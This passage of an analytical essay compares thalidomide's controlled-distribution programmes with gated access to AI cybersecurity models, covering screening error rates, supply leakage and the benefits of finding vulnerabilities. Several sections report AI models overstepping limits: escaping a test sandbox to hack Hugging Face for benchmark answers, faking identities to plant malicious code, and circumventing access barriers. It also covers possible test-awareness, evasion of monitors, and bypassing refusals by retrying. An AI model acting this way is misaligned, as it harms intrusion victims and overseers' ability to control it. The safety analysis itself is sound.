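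The same arithmetic applies to an AI company's applicants. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are malicious. If the company's check catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the others, it rejects 90 malicious applicants and 4,995 legitimate ones, and admits 10 malicious applicants.

| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
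| Rejected | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Admitted | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the rejected applicants are malicious, so a rejection is very weak evidence against anyone. The check is still useful because it reduces the share of malicious people from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 9,500 admitted users. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm ten malicious users could do.

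Catching more of the criminals wouldn't reduce the number of honest applicants rejected. If the check caught 99 of the 100, it would still reject 4,995 honest people, because that number depends only on how often it wrongly rejects them. At the pregnancy test's error rate of 0.2%, it would reject about 200. But a company that judges people from certificates and descriptions of their work is unlikely to be as accurate as a laboratory that measures a hormone.

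False alarms about pregnancy are also easier to correct. A repeat test or a few weeks' wait settles the question, whereas a rejected engineer has no such way to prove his good intentions. The company could offer a second review, which would reduce the wrongly rejected from 4,995 to about 250 if it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently. It would also admit nine of the 90 malicious applicants the first review had caught, raising the number with access from ten to 19. In practice, the second reviewer would probably see the same documents and repeat many of the same mistakes, so the appeal would help fewer honest applicants.

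Malicious applicants can also learn what gets through, so the 90% in the example may not stay fixed as it would for a chemical test. Even if the check caught 90% each time, about 41 of the 100 would get in if they all applied five times under different names. A pregnant woman has no reason to keep taking tests until one misses her pregnancy.

Checking individual requests creates further false alarms. If a filter wrongly flagged one harmless request in 1,000, an engineer who sent 200 requests a day would trigger it about once every five days. Usually that is only a nuisance, but it was more serious in July 2026, when intruders were inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The company's defenders had to investigate with open-weight models because proprietary ones refused their requests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging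 Face hack*.

OpenAI (2026) brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme after the attack. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, said that Daybreak Blue closes the gap that had left the company's defenders without the best models. That is true for organisations that enrol in advance, but one that first applies during an attack has to wait for a decision while the attack continues.

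### When the product exceeds its user's authority

The intruders at Hugging Face were several of OpenAI's AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the benchmark's answers.

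No check on users could have prevented this, because the user was OpenAI itself. A thalidomide capsule can harm a fetus only if somebody takes it, so a programme that controlled the patient's conduct controlled the danger. But an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps without asking permission for each one, can breach the safe-use condition even when its user keeps to it. After the attack, the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, concluded that goal-driven behaviour rather than malicious intent was perhaps the largest risk of such systems, according to Doan and Anderson in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*.

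Part of the problem is that people leave much of an authorisation unstated. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of its own evaluations, according to Digital Trends. In the most serious sequence, an agent created fake identities to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. According to OpenAI, the institute had authorised attacks only on a simulated network but had not told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet. It had also switched off the providers' cybersecurity filters. It found no evidence of real-world harm. A human tester would probably have known without being told not to deceive a stranger. Checking a customer's authority at the gate doesn't show whether the customer has explained the limits of that authority to the model.

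After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test for this behaviour called the ExploitGym Honeypot, which it describes in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and hid a second answer in the software that runs the test, outside the system the model was supposed to attack. Reaching that answer is hard, but easier than solving the assigned problem. A model fails if it attacks the forbidden location, no matter how many of its legitimate attempts were unsuccessful.

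GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting and without the usual safeguards, made a substantial attack on the forbidden location in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Sol's figure as 48%, perhaps because that figure covers other settings.

In the same test, without the safety instructions that OpenAI normally adds, the specialised models GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-5.6 Cyber exceeded their limits in 0.07% and 5.51% of runs respectively, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber always stayed within bounds when it had the instructions. A rate of 0.07% implies at least about 1,300 runs, since a single failure in fewer runs would round to a higher figure.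 If OpenAI also ran about 1,300 with the instructions, no failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.2%.

GPT-5.6 Cyber is based on GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is odd that its rate was only about a tenth of Sol's. Its extra training may have made it much more careful, or OpenAI may have used different tasks or settings for the two. Until that is clear, it would be unwise to rank all four models on one scale.

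The test is also narrow. It places two forbidden services next to extremely difficult problems, and OpenAI says that Astra's zero doesn't establish that the model would respect every boundary in real use. Another test supports this caution. It placed the models in office settings, mostly in low-stakes situations, and OpenAI ran it without the controls that might have stopped them. When shown a barrier such as an "access denied" message, Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%.

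A second reason for caution is that GPT-6 Cyber may have learned this kind of test. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that the model's training included a simulated evaluation mimicking the Hugging Face attack. If the model practiced on similar problems, the 0.07% partly measures how well it learned the exercise. OpenAI says it did not build such exercises to prepare Astra for the honeypot test, so Astra's result is somewhat better evidence that caution carries over to unfamiliar situations.

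A model might also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, citing The Verge, reports that OpenAI still worries about this and tries to make its tests realistic. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that in at least half of the honeypot runs Astra reasoned about how OpenAI would grade it, and argues that the setup is easy to recognise. By the post's count, though, only 3.4% of the well-behaved runs contained explicit reasoning about feigning good behaviour. The post suggests that Astra may be keeping such reasoning out of its written notes, which is possible but hard to test.

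The post also argues that Astra improved most on tests resembling the Hugging Face attack, and only two- or threefold in realistic office work. OpenAI's figures support the office-work claim only when the models have instructions on when to ask the user for approval. With those instructions, Sol produced an unintended outcome in 8.0% of tasks and Astra in 3.0%. Without them, the rates were 18.8% and 3.4%, more than a fivefold difference. The post's better evidence is its report that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra taking malicious actions, including attacks on open-source suppliers, in as many as 12% of simulated runs in which it was unclear whether the internet was off limits.

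A gate for AI agents therefore has to check the model's actions as well as the customer's identity and requests. One way is to ask the user before a consequential step, which more than halved Sol's rate of unintended outcomes in the office tests. This works only if the user is honest and pays attention.

OpenAI also monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers let it use tools, relying partly on the reasoning the model writes before it acts. This has the same weakness as the STEPS patient survey, because the evidence comes from the patient or model being checked. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Those findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, and the company says it is still investigating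 what they mean for more capable models.

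## Controlling supply: capsules, hosted models and copies

Even perfect checks at the point of sale don't protect people who get the product some other way. The argument for sale under conditions therefore depends on the supplier controlling supply. Control over thalidomide was tight in the United States and much looser in Brazil, while in India it went from loose to tight to loose again.

### One American seller

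Celgene could enforce STEPS because it was the only approved seller and supplied only registered pharmacies. Limiting each release to a 28-day supply made large-scale resale difficult. Capsules were also easier to control because they are physical objects that someone has to make and ship, and a patient who gives one away has one fewer for herself.

Legal sale also gave patients less reason to get the drug elsewhere, as some had done before 1998. In the mid-1990s, people with AIDS used buyers' clubs to import medicines the FDA had not approved, including thalidomide for the mouth ulcers and severe weight loss that the disease causes. No registry covered these buyers, so there is no reliable count of how many could have become pregnant or how many did.

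Refusing approval therefore did not keep thalidomide out of the country. It left some Americans taking the drug without any pregnancy test that the FDA could enforce. A registered pharmacy was a safer source for them than a club, but legal sale also led many people to take the drug who would never have joined a club. Most of the 124,000 patients in STEPS by the end of 2004 had cancer, and probably only a small fraction of them would have imported the drug themselves.

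### Brazil: one laboratory and no patient registry

Brazil also had a single source of thalidomide, but control failed as tablets passed from the ministry to patients. According to *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*, the Ministry of Health bought nearly 104 million tablets between 1998 and 2018, all from one public laboratory, and supplied them through the public health system. About 70% were for leprosy patients.

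| Period | Cases recorded in Brazil |
|---|---|
| Up to 1965 | About 300 affected children |
| 1969–1995 | 33 affected births, 20 of them in the 1980s |
| 1998 | One affected birth |
| 2005–2006 | Four affected children from three pregnancies |
| 2007 | Two affected births, without proof that the mothers took the drug |
| 2010 | One affected birth |
| 2015–2018 | Five exposed pregnancies, still under investigation in 2020 |

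These figures are almost certainly too low. By 1993 a leprosy patients' movement and a victims' association had counted 65 cases, about twice as many as researchers had documented, though they may have used looser criteria. By 2010 the federal government had identified and compensated 1,073 victims, roughly three times the number of published cases. That total includes people harmed before the drug was first withdrawn in 1962, so it can't be used to work out how many of the unpublished cases occurred after the drug returned.

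Several of the later cases involved tablets that the health system could no longer monitor. In 2005 a woman in the state of Rondônia, whose husband was taking thalidomide for ENL, took the drug without knowing she was pregnant. In 2006 a 17-year-old in Rio Grande do Sul took tablets prescribed for her mother's myeloma and gave birth to affected twins, one of whom died. In the 2010 case, a woman's treatment had been stopped because she wasn't using contraception, but she still had tablets at home and took several before she knew she was pregnant.

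STEPS banned patients from sharing capsules or keeping leftovers, but Celgene could not enforce either rule in their homes. The limits on each release of capsules therefore probably reduced the danger from sharing and leftovers but did not remove it.

A 2003 law in Brazil placed thalidomide under special control and health surveillance, but the detailed rules that now apply date from 2011. In between, the ministry's purchases rose from an average of 3.8 million tablets a year to 5.8 million, mostly because the drug was increasingly used for diseases other than leprosy. The affected births of 2005 to 2010 all came after the law but before the detailed rules.

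The 2011 rules resemble STEPS. Health authorities must register prescribers and accredit every dispensing centre. Only a pharmacist may dispense the drug, with at most a 30-day supply at a time. The doctor and patient sign a statement of responsibility, and women who could become pregnant must show that they are using contraception and have had pregnancy tests. The rules also made the ministry responsible for a national patient registry.

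Putting the rules into practice was harder. In 2016, 22 states reported 2,843 centres that dispensed thalidomide, and some were still doing so without accreditation. A 2015 survey of primary healthcare centres, including those that did not supply thalidomide, found that only 43% had a responsible pharmacist. The national registry did not yet exist when the review appeared in 2020. From 2011 to 2018 the ministry bought 38.3 million tablets and distributed 27.2 million to the states. The other 11 million may have been in stock, but without a registry nobody could trace the distributed tablets to individual patients.

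No one could calculate how often women became pregnant while taking thalidomide. Five reported exposures in four years do not establish an improvement on the 20 affected births in the 1980s, because researchers had searched for the earlier cases, whereas the recent ones depended on somebody reporting them. One study of births between 2005 and 2010 found more children with malformations typical of thalidomide in places that had received more tablets. This pattern would be expected if tablets were leaking from the controlled supply, but the correlation cannot establish what any particular mother took.

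### India: from gifts to more than forty manufacturers

India did not license thalidomide until 2002, but doctors there had been giving it to leprosy patients since 1966. According to *A history of thalidomide in India* (Wimmelbücker and Kar, 2023), Grünenthal, the original manufacturer, sent tablets free or at cost to doctors and charities, many of them connected with European missions. In 1967 a Swiss dermatologist in Mangalore asked for another package and advised the company to declare it as an anti-leprosy drug and a gift, so that it would "arrive safely". From the mid-1970s Grünenthal made recipients sign a declaration accepting responsibility for the drug's use, which protected the company from liability but did not establish whether a patient was pregnant.

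Grünenthal stopped these supplies in 1984, and two years later the Indian government made a leprosy institute the sole national distributor. This was the tightest control India ever had, and it left most patients without the drug. The institute used 100,000 tablets between 1986 and 1991, enough for little more than 1,000 people, probably fewer than 1% of those who might have benefited. Some doctors bypassed the institute, as the American buyers' clubs had bypassed the FDA. A leprosy project in Bombay got tablets from a colleague in Spain, and a doctor in Poona complained that a Brazilian trading company charged 15 times Grünenthal's price.

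Control then loosened quickly. The Indian government licensed thalidomide for ENL and myeloma in August 2002. By 2020 more than 40 manufacturers had entered the market, and some exported large quantities. Patients can now buy the drug from local pharmacies, or online after uploading a prescription. The 2012 guidelines for ENL call for a pregnancy test, a patient record and advice on using two contraceptives, but they bind only government institutions, and about 70% of Indians use private healthcare.

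India has no confirmed case of a child harmed by thalidomide. This is weak evidence of safety, because the country has no surveillance system for birth defects, and at least 25 genetic syndromes can cause similar limb malformations. Wimmelbücker and Kar think the risk was low before 2002, when supplies were small and most doctors were cautious, but that wider use has since created new dangers.

Such a system might find cases like one at a leprosy centre in Hyderabad. *Thalidomide in the treatment of erythema nodosum leprosum* (Upputuri, Pallapati and colleagues, 2020) reviews 102 patients treated there under the STEPS protocol between 2010 and 2015. One of the 28 women of reproductive age became pregnant after starting treatment and had an abortion at 11 weeks. The clinic could not make sure that the couple used two contraceptives, because her husband did not come to every follow-up visit.

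STEPS recorded one such pregnancy among about 6,000 women. If the risk were the same in both groups, there would be only about a 1% chance of either pregnancy occurring among the 28 Hyderabad patients. The women in STEPS were probably older than the Hyderabad patients, whose average age was 34, but it still seems likely that the same rules worked less well in Hyderabad. A third of the clinic's patients also dropped out, partly because of the distance and cost of travel, and a clinic can't easily recover leftover tablets from someone who no longer visits.

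### Four routes around an AI provider's gate

A gated AI capability can reach unauthorised people by four routes, and the provider's control over them varies a great deal.

The simplest way around the access controls on a hosted model is to use somebody else's account, which may be shared, sold or stolen. This is the closest equivalent of sharing a capsule, and the account security rules in the verified-access programmes are meant to prevent it. A borrowed account can serve many people at once, whereas a month's capsules treat one patient, but the provider can notice unusual use and close the account.

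Theft of the model's parameters is much more serious. When capsules disappear from a pharmacy, the next day's stock count is short. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the provider may not notice, and he can easily make more copies. With enough hardware, he can run the model like an open-weight one, and closing his account would not stop him.

A rival developer can also train its own model to imitate another model by learning from that model's answers. The rival never obtains the parameters, and what its model learns depends on which answers it can collect. Gated access helps because outsiders can't collect answers from a model they can't use. They may have access to a public version of the same model, such as Anthropic's Fable, but its safeguards are meant to hold back the dangerous answers. An imitation could still pick up general programming skill, some of which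 is useful for attacks.

Another company can independently train a model of similar ability with its own data and computers, and may publish the parameters. This involves no breach, and the first provider cannot prevent it by restricting access to its own model. India's 40 manufacturers made thalidomide independently in much the same way.

### Unauthorised users of Mythos Preview

According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first prominent restricted cybersecurity model, on the day Anthropic announced it, and went on using it regularly. Bloomberg relied on documents it had seen and one person who asked not to be named.

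Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds from Bloomberg's account that one member of the group was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, and that the group combined that member's access with leaked information about the company's past practices to work out where the model was. The group reportedly still had access to the model when Bloomberg's story appeared on 21 April.

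Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). In CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company added that it had found no breach outside its vendors' environments and no compromise of its own systems. It did not confirm that the reported breach had happened. The documents make it fairly likely that outsiders used the model. The claim that they did not use it for cyberattacks is harder to rely on, because it seems to come from the same anonymous account.

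If the report is right, the group gained access through a supplier that helped Anthropic develop its models, so it did not need to steal a copy of the model or submit a false application to Project Glasswing. The checks on customers did not cover that supplier. STEPS would have had the same problem if a warehouse worker had taken capsules before they reached a registered pharmacy.

David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought a leak was almost inevitable. About 40 companies had access, so thousands of their employees probably did too, and each new partner added more. This is a good reason to expect some unauthorised use of any gated model that many large organisations share. He also said that if a random online forum had got in, China already had. That is possible, but the forum case is very weak evidence for it. An intelligence service would also want the model's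 parameters, and nobody has suggested that the forum users obtained them.

### What a provider can see and switch off

In one respect, a hosted model is easier to control than a capsule. Every request passes through the provider, so the provider can end a user's access in minutes.

This happened to some authorised users of Mythos in June 2026. After a US export order shut down some versions of the model, the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access, while some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept the preview version (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). No drug regulator could have taken back capsules from selected patients in this way. The FDA could have stopped new sales of thalidomide, but patients would still have had up to a month's supply at home.

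The forum case shows the limits of this advantage. The provider can cut off only the users it knows about, and the reported group used Mythos Preview for days or weeks before the story appeared. Anthropic's statement refers to "a report", which suggests, but does not prove, that the company learned of the problem from outside, even though it could inspect every request.

How much a provider sees also depends on what its customers will accept, and many businesses don't want an AI company to keep their data. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combine zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026). Automated monitoring can catch an obviously harmful request as it happens. But if the monitor misses something and the provider kept no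 record, nobody there can review it later.

Ending access also achieves little if the former user can turn to an equally capable model elsewhere.

### How long a gated capability stays scarce

The most likely source of such a model is an open-weight developer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cybersecurity tasks, ranging from ones that a technically trained beginner could do to ones that usually need an expert. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, matched a closed model released five months before it.

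AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One contained a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model released seven months before it. AISI treats the network tests as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. The networks also had no defenders, so the results are a poor guide to attacks on a well-protected company.

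Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier version of the estimate, which combines many tests of general ability, gave three months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the general gap at four to eight months in December 2025. The newest cybersecurity figure is from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which reported on 16 October 2026 that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

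| Estimate | What it measures | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, before May 2026 | General ability | 3 |
| AISI, December 2025 | General ability | 4–8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| AISI, models of January–September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |

The cybersecurity figures show no clear trend. AISI found that the gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, and Epoch's October figure is at the longer end of AISI's range, but the two organisations use different tests. Both estimates could also be too long or too short. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so its estimate may be slightly too long. Developers who train their models to do well on public tests would make the delay look shorter than it is.

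Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so a delay of four to seven months would have put an open-weight equivalent on the internet between August and November. But an average delay can be a poor guide to how long one unusually large advance stays scarce, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps in cybersecurity ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. Epoch's October figure doesn't settle the question either, because six to seven months before mid-October is roughly mid-March to mid-April, about when Mythos Preview appeared.

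When an equivalent does appear, cost is unlikely to deter attackers. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards occasionally led it to refuse a task, but AISI got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

AI suppliers, then, control the supply of a capability only for a limited time, but that time can be valuable. If defenders use a gated model to find a flaw in a widely used program and its developer repairs it within three months, an attacker who gets an equivalent model after six months can't use that flaw against anyone who has installed the repair. The benefit depends on how many defenders have access and how quickly they act. Once an open-weight equivalent appears, the gate on the older model prevents little misuse, but legitimate users still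 have to pass through it.

US restrictions on thalidomide stayed in force even when other companies made the drug. Dozens of companies in India did so, but American patients could lawfully buy it only from sellers under FDA rules, which also cover the generic version. By contrast, no regulator can make every AI developer in the world restrict access to models with a given ability.

Poor control abroad also did less to undermine the American thalidomide scheme than it would to undermine controls on AI. Tablets shared in Rondônia could harm a child there, but posed little danger to a pregnancy in Ohio unless somebody carried them to the United States. An attacker can run an open-weight model in one country and break into a hospital's computers in another, so weak controls in any country matter to defenders in all the others.

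## How much harm one breach can do

No gate prevents every breach, so the case for selling a dangerous product depends on whether its benefits outweigh the harm from the remaining breaches. For thalidomide, that harm was clearly limited, because a breach exposed one pregnancy and made no other patient's pregnancy more likely. Woodcock still treated any verified exposure as a system failure that would oblige the FDA to take further action.

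In practice, this rule governed how the FDA responded to exposures, and the agency never made zero exposures a condition of continued sale. Thalidomide stayed on the market after STEPS recorded an exposure, and iPLEDGE continues despite more than 180 reported pregnancies in each of its recent reporting periods. The rule suits a product whose failures are small, because the regulator can correct the system after the first one, but it is much less useful if the first failure could be a disaster.

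### A rare large breach

Suppose 10,000 people use a gated product and 0.1% of them commit a breach each year. If each breach harms one person, the expected harm is ten people a year. These numbers are invented, but the breach rate is close to the pregnancy rate in iPLEDGE's registry.

If 99 breaches in 100 harm one person and the other harms 10,000, the average breach harms about 101 people (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10,000). At 10 breaches a year, the expected harm is about 1,010 people a year.

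| | Every breach harms one person | One breach in 100 harms 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches a year | 10 | 10 |
| Average number harmed per breach | 1 | 101 |
| Expected number harmed a year | 10 | 1,010 |
| Breach rate that would keep expected harm at 10 | 1 in 1,000 users | 1 in 101,000 users |

Limiting harm to ten people a year therefore requires a breach rate about 100 times lower in the second case, which is also far below the one exposure in about 6,000 women that STEPS recorded. A supplier that achieved this rate would struggle to prove it, because 95% confidence would require about 300,000 user-years without a breach, or 30 years of a programme this size.

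A good record is also less reassuring in the second case. The chance that none of a year's ten breaches is large is 90%, and the chance of going five years without a large breach is 61%. After those five years, the supplier would have seen 50 breaches and 50 people harmed, the same as in the first case.

The example also assumes that breaches are independent, which is reasonable for pregnancies but not for attacks on AI safeguards. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 users want to misuse the model, and each has a 10% chance of finding a way past its safeguards. That gives the same ten breaches. If one of them publishes a method that works for everybody, all 100 can use it, and the expected harm rises tenfold. Isotretinoin patients could also share tricks for faking a pregnancy test, but each would endanger only her own pregnancy. However, an AI provider that learns of the method can block it for every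 user at once, while a drug company can't quickly correct all its patients' contraception.

Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit for it. According to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), an attacker could have used the exploit to forge certificates and run a fake bank website that looked legitimate. The flaw has since been fixed. A criminal who got the exploit through a breach could have tried it on the customers of many banks.

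Counting victims, though, treats losing access to an account for a day as equal to a severe birth defect. If each victim of a cyberattack suffers a thousandth as much as a child harmed by thalidomide, the 1,010 victims amount to about one such child, and the AI gate does better than a drug gate that lets through ten such cases. But an attack that shut down hospitals, or a breach that helped someone spread a disease, could kill people, which would reverse the comparison. The estimate depends heavily on the chance and size of the worst breaches, for which there is hardly any data.

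A supplier can also reduce the harm per breach. If safeguards made the large breach 100 times rarer, at one in 10,000, the expected harm would fall from 1,010 people to about 20 without any change in the number of breaches. Celgene could do little to reduce the harm per breach because a single capsule could do the damage. AI providers can do more, for example by blocking ransomware even for approved testers or by giving customers a repair instead of direct use of the model. A breach would then be most dangerous in the small top tier, whose users may test power grids and the networks that move money between banks.

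### Benefits to people outside the programme

Thalidomide mainly benefited the patients who accepted its rules, while a child harmed by a breach had nothing to gain. Selling it under STEPS was still easy to justify, because about 124,000 seriously ill people got the drug and the programme recorded one fetal exposure.

Verified access to an AI model can help people outside the programme. When a software company uses Mythos to find and repair a flaw, every customer who installs the repair is safer. Anthropic argued in its progress report that repairs by its first partners would reduce risk for billions of people. This may be true because much of the world runs the same software, which is also why a breach could be so harmful. If these wide benefits materialise, they can justify more residual risk than thalidomide's benefits could.

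The main evidence of benefit is the number of flaws found. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and Anthropic's scans of open-source software found about 5,500 more by October. Help Net Security reported that more than 33,000 of the total are rated high or critical severity.

These figures come from only 33 organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, and Glasswing had about 200 members by the summer. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Scaling up from 33 members to 200 would multiply the figures by about six, so the estimate is plausible if the other members found as much. But organisations with a lot to report may have been more likely to answer the survey,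 and about 150 members joined only in June.

Outsiders can't check the partners' count either. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known security expert Bruce Schneier complained about the May figures that Anthropic "just says 'trust us'". The complaint is fair, but Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details, because a public list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. For open-source software, it partly solves the problem by publishing a hash for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a kind of digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone confirm later that the description hasn't changed. By November this public ledger had 7,349 entries, about a fifth of the flaws that Claude models had suspected in open-source code.

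Severity ratings are another weak point. Outside security firms reviewed 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical and confirmed that 91% were real but only 62% were that serious. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found a similar gap in Anthropic's published records. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a program's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If the 33,000 flaws rated serious were overrated as much as the firms found, about 20,000 would still be serious.

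The benefit of gated access is also limited to what defenders couldn't have achieved without it. Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Mozilla's experience suggests otherwise, since it fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times what it had found two versions earlier with a public Claude model. That wasn't a controlled comparison, and Mozilla may have searched harder. Other companies were already finding more flaws before Anthropic announced Mythos. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* counts 2,363 high-severity flaws published by 20 large vendors in July 2026, up from 433 a year earlier, but the steep rise was already under way in February.

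### How many flaws were repaired

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it or shields the system some other way. Punto Informatico reports over 9,300 patches (software repairs), equal to about 7% of the number of flaws in the October total. One patch can fix several flaws, and some flaws are too minor to be worth fixing. But even if every patch had repaired a different serious flaw, more than 70% of the serious ones would have remained.

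The record for open-source software is more detailed. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard that counts flaws from first suspicion to repair. Openwall (2026), a site where security specialists post notices, preserved the dashboard's May figures for reports and repairs.

| Open-source flaws found by Claude models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
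| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Repaired, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but part of the increase may come from a change in counting. By November, Anthropic had stopped counting many reports that duplicated its other findings (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number in May. Many reports were less than 90 days old, and finders customarily wait 90 days before making a flaw public. Some maintainers had repaired flaws without announcing it. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, were also so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to slow down. By November the 90 days had passed for the May reports, so overload is probably the main explanation.

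VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 217 repairs, which Poireault (2026) repeated in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. That count is probably too low, because VulnCheck also found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of known flaws, which usually lists a flaw around the time its repair comes out. In roughly two months to November, the ledger gained 15 repairs while the dashboard gained 208. Until Anthropic reconciles the two counts, 629 is the better figure, though it comes from Anthropic itself.

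VulnCheck's criticism of the reports themselves is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had judged 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic's new open-source scanner and decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and the other six were minor. The outside firms, by contrast, confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. The two results are compatible, because the scanner leaves the checking to maintainers and the firms' figure includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Curl is also only one project, but each false report takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a repair.

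VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. This could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that defenders acted before attackers did. The count also omits attacks that nobody noticed.

Companies that repair their own code patch flaws faster. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Security, a scanning product that then used a publicly available model. They didn't need a volunteer's help or access to Mythos, so their success is evidence that AI is useful in defence, but not that restricting access to Mythos is.

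### Permanent and temporary gates

Thalidomide has to stay restricted as long as people who can become pregnant take it, because nothing one patient does makes the capsules safer for the next. But software repairs accumulate, so restricting access to a dangerous AI capability for only a few months can do lasting good.

Anthropic has described its gate partly in these terms. In its April launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company warned that defending the world's software might take years, while AI would advance substantially within months. In August, it wrote that Project Glasswing had given defenders "a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities" before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. Anthropic hopes defenders will eventually gain a permanent advantage, and it always planned to release models of this class more widely once its safeguards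 were good enough. Each model's gate may therefore be temporary, even though the access programme continues and takes in new models.

The value of such a window depends on how many repairs people install before it closes. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers of open-source software repaired 532 of the reported flaws, or about 97 a month. At that pace, the other 4,458 would take nearly four years, but many of those reports won't need a repair. If maintainers everywhere accepted only the share of reports that curl's did, about 600 repairs would remain, which would take six months. Curl is probably an extreme case, so the true figure is likely somewhere in between, and new reports keep arriving. Open-weight models have recently matched the best closed ones on cybersecurity after four to seven months.

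If repairs continue to lag, finding more flaws adds little protection and creates a new danger. By November, outside firms had confirmed about 6,000 of Anthropic's findings, but fewer than 1,900 of those had been reported to the software's maintainers. Some of the rest are duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that it holds many confirmed flaws that it has not had the capacity to report. A thief who obtained those files would have a list of targets unknown to the maintainers, without needing access to the model.

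The gate is still useful despite the delay. Without the gate, attackers would have had the model on the same day as defenders, when even fewer flaws had been repaired. Defenders can also use the time to tighten default settings, require a second proof of identity at login and keep better logs, all of which help against unrepaired flaws. Software companies can have a model check new code before release, which keeps some flaws from reaching users.

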